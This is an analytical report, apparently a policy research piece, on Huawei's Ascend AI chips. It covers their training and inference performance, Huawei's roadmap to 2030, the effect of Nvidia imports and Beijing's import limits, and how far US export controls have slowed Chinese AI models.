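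The claim is therefore feasible, but Meituan did not name the chips. Cunningham infers that they were 910Bs because Meituan said they had less memory than the H800's 80 gigabytes, which rules out the 910C and the 950. Another Chinese company's chip could also fit that description. Meituan reported no irrecoverable failures but did not disclose how long the run took or how much of the chips' speed it used. Benchmarks place LongCat near Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the leading models.

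Cunningham estimates that 50,000 950DTs could pre-train a model like Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days. The same number of GB300s could theoretically do it in about five. Cunningham assumes that Moonshot used as much training data as Meituan, and the estimate covers only the final run. Experiments and failed attempts usually take several times as much computing.

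### DeepSeek's inference on Ascend

Inference has gone much better. Shan, Quilici and Chen found that DeepSeek had designed V4 partly with Ascend inference in mind, and Huawei demonstrated support for the model the day it was released. AMD's equivalent chip, which lacked that preparation, was almost unusable at first but became more than 100 times faster within 26 days as programmers improved its software. In September DeepSeek released Ascend versions of six of its basic programming tools, which it had previously written for Nvidia's chips.

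DeepSeek then published the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash for customers on 950DTs, along with data from two hours of live service. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports a median wait of 277 milliseconds for the first token and a speed of about 138 tokens per second after that. The requests were very long, averaging 98,000 tokens.

DeepSeek had already stored the results for 97.2 percent of that input from earlier requests, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026), which left only about 2,800 new tokens to process per request. Each chip processed about 26,000 new tokens per second, and this is the figure that reflects its speed. Counting the stored tokens raises it to nearly 930,000.

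DeepSeek also compared the 950DT with an unnamed rival. In *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, 赵 (2026) infers that the rival is Nvidia's B200 or GB200, because DeepSeek's software lists that generation as the other hardware it supports. The table combines 赵's revenue figure with figures from 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) and 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*.

| Measure | 950DT as a share of the rival |
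|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic speed | 18% |
| Prefill output | 33% |
| Revenue per chip per hour | 37% |
| Decode output | 42% |
| Speed for each user when few are connected | 94% |

The decode result is close to what the twofold gap in bandwidth would predict. The impressive result in the last row is little evidence of how good the chip is. 钛媒体 reports that the 950DT is only 7 percent behind with eight users but 64 percent behind with 256. A gap of 7 percent is smaller than the difference in either bandwidth or arithmetic, so with so few users, fixed delays such as sending messages between chips probably limit the speed. Companies have to serve many users at once to make money, and at that load the 950DT's weaker hardware puts it further behind.

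钛媒体 credits software for making the 950DT perform better than its arithmetic speed would suggest. DeepSeek may have little more to gain from software improvements, at least in attention, the part of the calculation that relates each token to earlier ones. 赵 says DeepSeek's software reaches 425 trillion operations per second in prefill and 372 trillion in decode, or 98.5 and 86.1 percent of the hardware's limit. Both pairs of numbers imply a limit of about 432 trillion. If the calculation uses 16-bit numbers, a full-speed 950DT should reach about 500 trillion, so DeepSeek may have one of the slower variants.

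Shan and Patel consider the Ascend software "already mature and well developed", while Epoch AI thinks CANN is still years behind CUDA. Shan and Patel's view fits DeepSeek's inference, which some of China's best engineers have tuned for a few models. It is harder to accept for training, or for a company that wants to run an unusual model without a team of specialists. DeepSeek's published code should help such a company.

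DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026). Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the chips would run models and that DeepSeek had no current plans to train on them (Сизов, *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei*, 2026). Delivery could take more than a year because Huawei can make only a few hundred thousand 950DTs in 2026. Neither company has confirmed the plan.

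赵 cites several sources who say that DeepSeek will train its next major model on the next generation of Ascends. Bloomberg's source was talking about the 950DT, so the two reports don't contradict each other. DeepSeek reportedly could not train R2 on Ascends.

A purported transcript that spread online gives a smaller number for the chips DeepSeek already had by mid-2026. It covers a July session in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions. In it, Liang says DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek paused its fundraising because Liang was frustrated that the discussions had become public, which is good evidence of a leak but doesn't prove that every line of the transcript is accurate.

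Four Ascend 950s per B200 is a reasonable ratio for inference. Sixteen thousand 950s provide about 8,000 H100 equivalents and 4,000 B200s provide about 10,000, so the arithmetic alone gives five to one. DeepSeek's December revenue figures imply 2.7 to one. For training, Cunningham's estimate of between eight and ten to one is more appropriate. Cunningham also calculates that 16,000 Ascends could handle roughly all of DeepSeek's paid traffic and much of its post-training, which fits other evidence of how the company uses them.

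### Where Huawei has installed its chips

David Wang said in September 2026 that more than 1,000 Huawei supernodes had gone to over 370 customers. That is an average of fewer than three per customer, or about 1,000 chips if all of them are 384-chip systems. That many chips is enough to serve a large model but far too few to pre-train a leading one. A few customers probably have many more, but Wang did not name any or give a breakdown.

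The largest Huawei site with a detailed public estimate is the company's own data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its capacity at about 81,000 H100e. That would take about 105,000 chips if all were 910Cs, but some are probably older 910Bs, so the chip count is likely higher. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 950DTs would provide almost exactly as much arithmetic capacity as Horinger has now.

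Epoch AI based the estimate largely on satellite images. It worked out how much power the cooling equipment on each building could support, then how many chips that power could run. It counted a building as operating if the images showed moving fans or parked cars. By this estimate, the site more than quadrupled in 14 months.

| Date | Capacity (H100e) | Power for computing (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
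| June 2025 | 19,000 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 41,000 | 87 |
| August 2026 | 81,000 | 170 |
| December 2026 (projected) | 104,000 | 216 |
| February 2028 (projected) | 141,000 | 351 |

The capacity is close to 470 H100e per megawatt in every row but the last, so any error in the power estimate would cause a proportional error in the number of chips. The estimated cost of $6.4 billion also appears to depend on power, at about $38 million per megawatt. Neither figure shows whether Huawei has filled the racks. Epoch AI does allow for empty racks in the building planned for 2028, where it assumes Huawei will fill about 76 percent of the space for 100,000 Ascend 950s.

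### The roadmap to 2030

The table gives Huawei's roadmap with the earlier dates for the Ascend 960 that it announced in September 2026.

| Chip | Planned date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 960DT | first quarter of 2027 | twice the 950's arithmetic |
| 960PR | third quarter of 2027 | a second version of the 960 |
| 970 | late 2028 | twice the 960's arithmetic, 14.4 terabytes per second of bandwidth |
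| 980 | 2029 | not published |
| 990 | 2030 | first Ascend with stacked logic |

*Huawei Connect 2026* (Li, 2026) reports Huawei's claim that the new 960 supernode can train and run models with up to 10 trillion parameters. Its 4,096 chips should do 8-bit arithmetic as fast as the 8,192 chips in the Atlas 950. If the 960 performs as planned, needing half as many chips would make the system more reliable.

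The earlier date also changes the comparison with Nvidia. Epoch AI expected Nvidia's lead in FP4 arithmetic to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027. The 17.5 figure appears to compare Nvidia's new Rubin chip with the 950, since Huawei had not planned to release the 960 until the end of 2027. Against a 960DT released in the first quarter, the lead would be about 9 times. Epoch AI still expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind through 2030. The 970 should roughly match the B200, which Nvidia released in late 2024.

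Huawei will find it hard to quadruple the speed of its chips by 2028 because SMIC's next process fits only about 20 percent more transistors into the same area. With no other improvement, an Ascend 970 would need more than three times as much logic silicon as an Ascend 950. Huawei would have to use bigger dies or put more of them in each package, and either would lower its yields. Better circuit design could provide some of the gain.

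In the longer term, Huawei plans to use LogicFolding, which stacks two or more layers of logic. This would fit more transistors into each square millimetre of chip area without making them smaller. Signals could also take a short vertical path instead of a long one across the die, which would save time and power. Huawei hopes that by 2031 two layers of 5-nanometre-class logic will match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process.

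Stacking memory directly on logic could also increase memory bandwidth. Data normally enters a logic die through its edges. Doubling a die's width and height quadruples its area and the arithmetic it can do, but only doubles the length of its edges. Stacked memory could send data through the die's whole surface. This would be a step beyond stacking logic on logic, which by itself widens the gap between arithmetic and bandwidth.

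Huawei is starting with folded phone chips, which are small and draw only about 10 watts. It reports that its 2026 folded Kirin chip has 54 percent higher density and 41 percent lower power than before. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, and in a folded chip, heat from the lower layer has to escape through the upper one.

Low yield is the other difficulty. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer stacks of phone dies would work, but only about 1 percent of two-layer stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies would. Huawei could avoid most of this loss by testing dies first and stacking only good ones. But Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding depends mostly on machines that bond whole wafers together, bad dies included. However, China can still import most of the bonding equipment.

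Even if Huawei meets its 2030 date, Nvidia will probably stack logic first. Nvidia's Feynman generation, expected in 2028, will reportedly stack logic made on TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process. Two such layers would hold more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, nearly four times the density of the process Huawei will probably use for the 970 in 2028.

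## Whether imported Nvidia chips help or hinder Huawei

Huawei has probably lost few sales to imported Nvidia chips so far, because it cannot make enough Ascend chips to meet demand. The imports may have slowed the development of Huawei's software, particularly for training. But they have also helped Huawei indirectly, since Chinese developers train models on Nvidia chips and then run some of them on Ascends. Imports several times larger than Huawei's output could seriously harm the company, but Beijing has not allowed anything close to that.

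### Market shares in 2025 and 2026

Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction*. This is close to the roughly 800,000 that SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI estimated Huawei produced, and four times the ceiling that the head of BIS gave Congress. Alibaba's T-Head shipped 265,000, while Cambricon and Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin shipped about 116,000 each. Chinese suppliers together had 41 percent of the AI server chip market, and Nvidia had 55 percent.

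Nvidia's lead then shrank quickly. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in China, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. These figures come from the market research firm IDC, as reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

Other estimates differ widely. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) cites the brokerage Bernstein, which thought Huawei had already caught up in 2025.

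| Source | Period | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | 2025 | 55% | about 20% |
| Bernstein | 2025 | about 40% | about 40% |
| IDC | first half of 2026 | 34% | 28% |
| Bernstein (forecast) | 2026 | about 8% | about 50% |

The first Huawei figure follows from the report that Huawei made about half of all Chinese suppliers' shipments.

Bernstein may be measuring market share by revenue, which would favour Huawei if many of Nvidia's shipments were cheap cards. Even so, its 2026 forecast of 8 percent for Nvidia looks too low. Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026. If that is half the market, Nvidia's 8 percent would be about $2 billion, or less than $3,000 for each of the 678,000 chips it shipped by June. By comparison, an RTX Pro 5500 costs about $11,400.

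The IDC figure is puzzling too, because Nvidia's H20 sales had stopped in April 2025 and hardly any H200s had arrived by June 2026. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not say which products it counted or whether they included banned chips like the B200. The 2025 shares imply about 2.2 million Nvidia chips that year, well above the 1.5 million H20s that ChinaTalk counts from the chip's launch to the ban. Both IDC counts must include a lot of other hardware, perhaps weaker cards that Nvidia could sell without a licence, so shares of units are a poor guide to shares of computing power.

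Both companies' leaders describe a larger shift than IDC does. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huang put Nvidia's share at zero, which makes sense only for its advanced data-centre chips. Huawei's Eric Xu said in September 2026 that Ascend was outselling Nvidia in China, though he admitted that data on Nvidia's share were hard to collect (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)). Xu's claim may well be true by revenue, or for the months since June.

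### When an import displaces an Ascend

An imported Nvidia chip displaces a Huawei sale only if the buyer would otherwise have bought an Ascend chip. Suppose Chinese companies want 100 units of computing power in a year, Huawei can supply 40, and buyers choose Nvidia whenever they can.

| Units imported | Units Huawei sells | Demand left unmet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 |
| 30 | 40 | 30 |
| 60 | 40 | 0 |
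| 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The first 60 imported units displace nothing. After that, each one costs Huawei a unit of sales.

Cancelled orders don't necessarily reduce Huawei's sales. Suppose buyers want 100 units and Huawei has only 40 to sell. If 30 imported Nvidia units go to companies that then cancel their Ascend orders, buyers still want another 70, which is more than Huawei can supply. Huawei loses sales only if the remaining buyers can't use Ascends or would rather wait for Nvidia chips.

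Ascends probably can't meet some of the demand, because they are much less useful for training. Suppose 40 of the 100 units are for training, and Ascends can only do inference. Companies can then import 40 units for training without displacing any Ascends. Huawei can supply 40 of the remaining 60 units, so imports for inference start to displace Ascends after the first 20. The effect on Huawei therefore depends on what companies use imported chips for as well as how many they buy.

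China is still in the top rows of the table. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of about 870,000 H100s in 2026, while companies had received perhaps 30,000 to 50,000 H200s by November. Huawei has said it cannot meet Chinese demand. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei also raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent, telling customers that components were scarce. Huawei would be unlikely to raise the price that much if it were losing customers to Nvidia.

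Companies kept ordering Ascends even when H200s seemed to be on the way. The Financial Times' *Huawei’s AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China* reported on 1 May 2026, almost five months after Trump announced the H200 sales, that Huawei's $12 billion forecast was based on orders already received, mostly for the 950PR. Some buyers may have ordered Ascends because they expected Beijing to block the H200s, so these orders do not show what they would do in an open market.

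The shortage also predates the H20 ban. By early 2024, demand for Ascend chips was strong enough that Huawei slowed its phone production to make more of them (Fortune (2024)). Chinese customers can prefer Nvidia and still buy everything Huawei makes. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, wrote in 2025 that Chinese companies preferred even the H20 for many applications, but also that Huawei could not meet rising demand.

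Releasing the 600,000 H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong would probably not change this. Their combined computing power equals about 70 percent of what Huawei is expected to supply in 2026. Demand is hard to measure, but ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than $35 billion worth of RTX Pro 5500 cards. Even if only a third of those orders reflected real demand, that third would be worth about as much as Huawei expects to earn from all its AI chips this year.

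McGuire considers a much larger case, with Nvidia exporting three million H200s to China in one year. That would be more than three times Huawei's output and more than all the computing power ChinaTalk counts inside China at the end of 2025. A university tender in October listed H200s at about 219,000 yuan each. At that price, three million would cost roughly 660 billion yuan, about what Morgan Stanley thinks the whole Chinese AI chip market could be worth in 2030. The price would be lower if sales were unrestricted, but companies that spent anything near that much on Nvidia chips would have much less left for Ascends.

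### Lost revenue

Imports could reduce Huawei's revenue before they reduce its sales volume, because Huawei can charge more when customers have few alternatives. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 include 320,000 950DTs at a guessed price of $20,000 each. If competition from Nvidia lowered that price by 10 percent, Huawei would lose about $640 million even if it still sold every chip.

It is less clear that this would slow Huawei down. Its output depends mainly on how much high-bandwidth memory it can get, and extra revenue does not let it buy memory legally from Samsung or SK Hynix. Its other businesses can also pay for investment. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, nearly as much as its AI chips earned in 2025 ($7.5 billion, according to the Financial Times).

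Smaller Chinese chip designers may have more to lose from Nvidia imports than Huawei does. Cambricon has no phone business to fall back on, so a drop in AI chip sales would hurt it more directly. Lower sales at Cambricon and other rivals could help Huawei, which competes with them for SMIC's wafers and CXMT's memory. Nobody seems to have studied how large this effect might be.

Lost revenue could matter more later in the decade, when Epoch AI expects Chinese memory to be much less scarce. Memory suppliers have to decide now whether to expand production for that period. CXMT will invest more in memory for AI chips if it expects Huawei to have customers in 2029, and a large, lasting flow of Nvidia chips would make those customers less certain. This is probably the strongest argument that imports hurt Huawei's sales, but it depends on expected imports over many years, so one shipment of H200s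 would have little effect.

### Staying on CUDA

Imported Nvidia chips can hold Huawei back even when they don't displace any Ascends, because developers who stay on Nvidia chips keep improving CUDA, whereas Huawei's CANN would benefit if they moved to Ascends. Eric Xu has compared the pull of a software ecosystem to Apple users' loyalty to iOS (Caixin Global (2025)).

The timing of recent changes gives this some support. Huawei made CANN open source in August 2025 (Caixin Global (2025)), four months after the H20 ban. In September, Tencent announced that it had "fully adapted" its AI infrastructure to Chinese hardware, according to Semafor's *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements* (2025). A year later, HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design unit, said the software barrier had weakened over the previous 18 months, a period that began around the time of the ban.

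But HiSilicon gave a different reason. According to ServerNews, it said that changes in AI model design had led developers to rethink their methods and rely less on CUDA's special features. Huawei has an obvious interest in saying that CUDA matters less, but DeepSeek's work on Ascend does suggest that at least the best engineers can move a model to new hardware if they want to.

DeepSeek also shows that a company can use both platforms. People who spoke to the Financial Times said it designed V4 partly for inference on Ascends but did most of the training on Nvidia chips. Using Nvidia chips did not stop DeepSeek from working on CANN, but it meant that the company's training experience mostly improved its CUDA code.

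Code written for CUDA ties a company to Nvidia less firmly than it once did. Tom's Hardware reports that Kunlunxin has software that translates CUDA programs to run on its own chips. Huawei has added circuits to the Ascend 950 that suit CUDA's style of programming. If these methods work well, some code Chinese developers write for Nvidia chips will eventually run on Chinese ones. China's chip designers also have several competing software systems, so developers who leave CUDA don't all switch to Huawei's CANN.

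Another shipment would probably have little effect because China already has so many Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 900,000 H100e of legally imported and smuggled foreign chips, and Chinese companies rent roughly another million H100e abroad. Most of this computing power runs on CUDA. Blocking 50,000 H200s would not force the companies using it to learn CANN, and allowing the shipment would do little to keep them on CUDA. A total cut-off, including rentals, would push them toward CANN much more strongly.

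### Training on Nvidia and inference on Ascend

Nvidia chips can also increase demand for Ascends when developers use them to train models that companies then run on Ascends. DeepSeek's V4, for example, was a good reason to buy a 950PR. If DeepSeek had been unable to train V4, there would have been one fewer leading Chinese model to run on Huawei's chips.

Splitting work between Nvidia and Chinese chips seems to be common. According to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, leading Chinese developers still rely largely on Nvidia to train their models, then use more Chinese hardware to run them. This gives Huawei time to improve its training software while selling chips for inference, and customers do not have to risk an expensive training run on a platform that may fail.

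DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips shows the risk of pushing companies to switch from Nvidia early. According to Tom's Hardware, China also had to roll back its demands that companies use Chinese chips for training because those chips were not good enough. Forcing more companies to switch early might have produced better training software for Ascends, but also more failed models, leaving fewer for Ascends to run.

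Imported Nvidia chips can hurt Huawei because companies that have enough of them have less reason to help it fix its problems. Meituan trained a large model on Chinese chips, but the best-known developers have mostly avoided doing so. The effect of imports is harder to judge because a company that can't import H200s may rent chips in Malaysia and train there. The BIS rule of November 2026 could make renting abroad more difficult. If it does, imported H200s will become more valuable to Chinese developers, and a shortage of them will put more pressure on Huawei to offer a real alternative for training.

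### Studying foreign hardware

Chinese engineers could learn from Nvidia's chips by taking them apart or measuring how they behave. There is very little public evidence that this has helped Huawei. None of the teardowns or production studies of Huawei's Ascend chips shows that Huawei copied any part of their design from an imported Nvidia chip.

Some features of the Ascend 950, such as its support for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers and its new circuits for CUDA-style programs, resemble those of Nvidia's chips. These similarities are weak evidence of copying, because Nvidia publishes a good deal about how to program its chips and many companies have adopted the same number formats.

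Even if Huawei did study Nvidia's chips closely, importing more would add little to what it could learn. A laboratory needs only a few chips, and China has had hundreds of thousands for years. Banning new H200 sales might delay Huawei's first look at that chip if smugglers had not already brought some into China.

Huawei's main problem seems to be manufacturing rather than design knowledge. McGuire attributes the limits of its chips to SMIC's 7-nanometre process, and Eric Xu also blames manufacturing. Taking apart an H200 shows what TSMC and SK Hynix made, but not how to run their factories. There is better evidence of copying for chipmaking machines, which Huawei's affiliate SiCarrier was set up to imitate.

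### The argument for selling

In July 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended H20 sales by arguing that they would limit Huawei's share of the global market. He said the United States was not selling its best chips, "but we can deprive Huawei" (Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025)). Fewer sales at home would presumably leave Huawei with less money and experience for competing abroad.

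The decision on the H200 that December followed similar reasoning. Officials considered options from selling no AI chips to flooding the market to "overwhelm" Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. They chose something in between, and believed that Huawei could make a few million 910Cs in 2026. If they had been right, Huawei could have met far more of China's demand, and imports would have displaced its chips much sooner. Their policy made more sense on their estimate than it does on Epoch AI's.

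Given Huawei's actual supply, there may be no quantity of H200s that would hurt Huawei much while adding little to Chinese AI. Small sales give China more computing power and take almost no business from Huawei. If sales were large enough to overwhelm Huawei, Chinese developers would gain several times as much computing power as Huawei can supply.

Nvidia's own argument depends more on software. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei first, because models around the world might then run best on non-American hardware. He also warned, according to Tom's Hardware, against letting open-source AI develop on a foreign platform while closed models stay on the American one. Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models, so their choice of hardware can influence developers in other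 countries.

This argument is better than the one about lost sales because it does not depend on how many Ascends Huawei can make. Huang also does not need to show that sales stop China from building frontier models, which he thinks China would do anyway. But companies can train on Nvidia chips and still optimise their models for Ascends, as DeepSeek did with V4 in the same month as the interview. Selling H200s for training would not prevent this, and Beijing does not want companies to use H200s for inference.

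### The argument against selling

McGuire argues that Huawei is too far behind for its progress to justify loosening export controls. China is so short of computing power that even H20s would be valuable to its companies, and H200s far more so. In this view, Nvidia sales help Chinese developers immediately and do not slow Huawei, which will sell everything it makes anyway.

The market evidence of 2026 supports McGuire's argument on sales. The argument is weaker on software, where imports could slow Huawei even during a shortage. It is weakest in McGuire's own example of three million H200s, because buyers might well cut back on Ascends. The scenario that gives China the most computing power would then also harm Huawei the most. McGuire would probably answer that this scenario would still be bad for the United States on balance, since China would get the computing power immediately and any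 harm to Huawei would take years to matter.

McGuire also says imports could help Huawei directly. If Nvidia chips met more of China's own demand, China could export more Ascends to data centres in other countries. Sacks predicted the opposite. Huawei supplies few customers abroad so far, but it has been exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times. During a shortage, McGuire's prediction seems more likely than Sacks's, at least for inference chips.

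### A captive market

Opponents of US export controls often argue that the controls created Huawei's AI business by removing its main competitor. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says his company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls. According to 凤凰网, he has complained that the controls hand Huawei a $50 billion market. Reuters, in an article carried by AsiaOne, also writes that they helped Huawei become a prominent supplier.

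There is good evidence that Nvidia's absence increased demand for Chinese chips. Fortune (2025) reported that Cambricon's revenue rose about 4,300 percent in the year of the H20 ban, though from a very small base. In 2025, MERICS analyst Antonia Hmaidi expected Nvidia to remain dominant for the foreseeable future, but in June 2026 told the Associated Press that Nvidia "has definitely lost significant ground to Huawei". In the meantime, Nvidia's chips had become much harder for Chinese companies to buy, though the chips themselves had not got worse.

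Huawei could not take over most of what Nvidia lost, though. According to Fortune, Nvidia's sales forecast for a single quarter of 2025 would have been $8 billion higher without the restrictions, which is more than Huawei earned from AI chips all year. The Financial Times cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that all Chinese suppliers combined will sell about $21 billion worth in 2026. If the market is worth $50 billion, most of it is going to non-Chinese suppliers or not being served.

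The 95 percent figure comes from Nvidia, and Tom's Hardware calls it hard to verify. It also describes a market in which Huawei had already lost its manufacturer. Caixin Global writes that the first Ascend 910 outperformed the mainstream Nvidia chips of its day, but American sanctions cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Nvidia's dominance in 2022 was therefore partly a result of earlier controls. Without any American restrictions, China would have had more Nvidia chips, but also Ascends made by TSMC with Korean memory.

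The ban on finished chips gave Huawei customers, but the controls on TSMC's services, memory and chipmaking machines kept it from supplying most of them. It is therefore misleading to ask whether "the controls" as a whole helped Huawei. Because memory is the bottleneck in its production, Huawei would probably gain much more from relaxed memory controls than it loses from H200 imports.

Washington can no longer end Huawei's captive market by itself. It has been willing to license Nvidia's H200 since late 2025, but Chinese rules have been a major reason Nvidia's chips are kept out. ServerNews reports that the first H200 shipments made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its second quarter.

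### Beijing's reasons for limiting imports

China's restrictions grew in the second half of 2025. In July, regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 (Caixin Global (2025)). In September, Beijing banned purchases of certain Nvidia chips, one day before Huawei announced its roadmap. The government has also required some organisations to install Chinese chips and has helped pay for them through energy subsidies and investment.

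For a time, conflicting Chinese and US rules made H200 imports almost impossible. The Financial Times reported in May 2026 that Beijing had told companies to support Chinese producers and use Nvidia chips only abroad. The United States required Chinese customers to use the chips only in China. Chinese customs cleared none. Beijing later let in limited numbers for training, but it still wants companies to prefer Chinese chips for inference.

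McGuire wrote in December 2025 that Beijing's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. When Huawei published its roadmap that September, Tilly Zhang of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics similarly called it "good timing for China to show strength and gain negotiating leverage", according to The Star's *Huawei bypasses Nvidia AI chips in touting key breakthrough for China* (2025).

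Sacks came to a different conclusion a few days after Trump approved the H200. He said China was "rejecting our chips," and he believed it wanted semiconductor independence (Bloomberg Government, *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says*, 2025).

Later events fit Sacks's explanation better. If Beijing had refused the H20 only to get a better chip, it should have accepted the H200 in large numbers, but eleven months later it was still blocking most of them. Beijing could be holding out for Blackwells, but that would be expensive, since Chinese companies are paying about three times the previous year's price for H200 servers.

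China also has commercial reasons to avoid depending on foreign chips. Washington allowed sales of the H800 and then banned them, and did the same with the H20 before reversing the ban. A Chinese company that builds a service around the H200 has to consider that the next administration or Congress may cut off its supply. Eric Xu's case for Ascend chips is that their supply is guaranteed, even though they are slower than foreign chips. Keeping Nvidia out also signals to SMIC and CXMT that there will be buyers for the chips they plan to make in 2028 and 2029.

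Beijing's import limits hurt Chinese AI companies now. Because Huawei can't meet demand, when an H200 stays in Hong Kong, the customer usually gets no chip rather than an Ascend. In the earlier example, Beijing could admit 20 units for inference as well as 40 for training before Huawei lost any sales. The actual limits are much stricter than necessary to protect Huawei's current sales, so they make sense mainly as a way to protect future investment and move developers off CUDA.

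Allowing H200s for training weakens the second aim, because companies depend on CUDA most for training, and CANN most needs experienced users in that area. Beijing is accepting a longer dependence on Nvidia for training so that Chinese developers can keep up with American ones.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, mainly for inference, which Beijing wants to reserve for domestic chips like Huawei's 950PR. These orders will test how firmly Beijing holds to that preference. Nvidia's limited production should keep deliveries small at first. If several hundred thousand cards arrive in 2027, just as Huawei's output grows, they would be more likely than H200s bought for training to displace Huawei's Ascend chips.

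## How far export controls have slowed Chinese AI

US export controls have probably set back China's best AI models by only a few months so far, even though they have severely cut the country's supply of chips. In 2026 the leading Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind the leading American ones, and the controls may explain about half of that gap. Chinese developers have made up for much of the missing computing power with good methods, rented chips and lessons from American models. They have also not yet felt the full shortage, because several supply routes closed only recently.

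### Chips, computing power and models

Supporters of the export controls tend to cite chip production, where China is furthest behind, while critics tend to cite the quality of Chinese models, where it is closest to catching up.

| Outcome | American lead |
|---|---|
| AI chips produced in 2026, Nvidia against Huawei | more than 25 times the computing power |
| Computing power acquired since 2022, United States against China | about 7 times |
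| Best public models in 2026 | roughly 4 to 8 months |

China acquires far more computing power than it produces, because it also imports and smuggles chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that developers had used Western hardware to train more than 90 percent of 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, so Huawei's weakness in AI hardware did little harm to those models.

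Export controls may have held back Huawei even though the gap between models is small, and Huawei's low output is not evidence that they also held back DeepSeek.

### The gap between the best models

Analysts usually measure the gap by how much earlier an American company released a comparable model. The longest series uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

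At the end of 2025, the highest-scoring Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, had about 145 points, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 154. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so the nine-point gap equals a little under eight months of progress.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a similar lag when it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. V4 Pro scored level with OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. CAISI gave each model a single ability score based on a statistical fit across 35 models and 16 benchmarks. The fit assumes that a model's chance of success on a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty.

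DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only about two months. The difference comes mostly from the choice of tests. On school competition mathematics, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent and GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best public model, scored 96 to 100, so these tests can hardly separate the two. On PortBench, where models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and has never published PortBench, so developers cannot train on its questions.

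Later Chinese models did somewhat better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model released in June by Z.ai, a Beijing company also called Zhipu. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has concentrated on hacking skills. In July, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that this gap had "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from Moonshot AI and Claude Mythos 5 from the American company Anthropic.

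| Chinese model | Similar American model | Type of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | general | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | general | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | hacking | 4 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | hacking | 4 months |

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) also describes a short delay. Anthropic, where the researchers work, announced in April that its Claude Mythos Preview could build complete software exploits on its own. Five months later, the researchers found strong abilities of the same kind in Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

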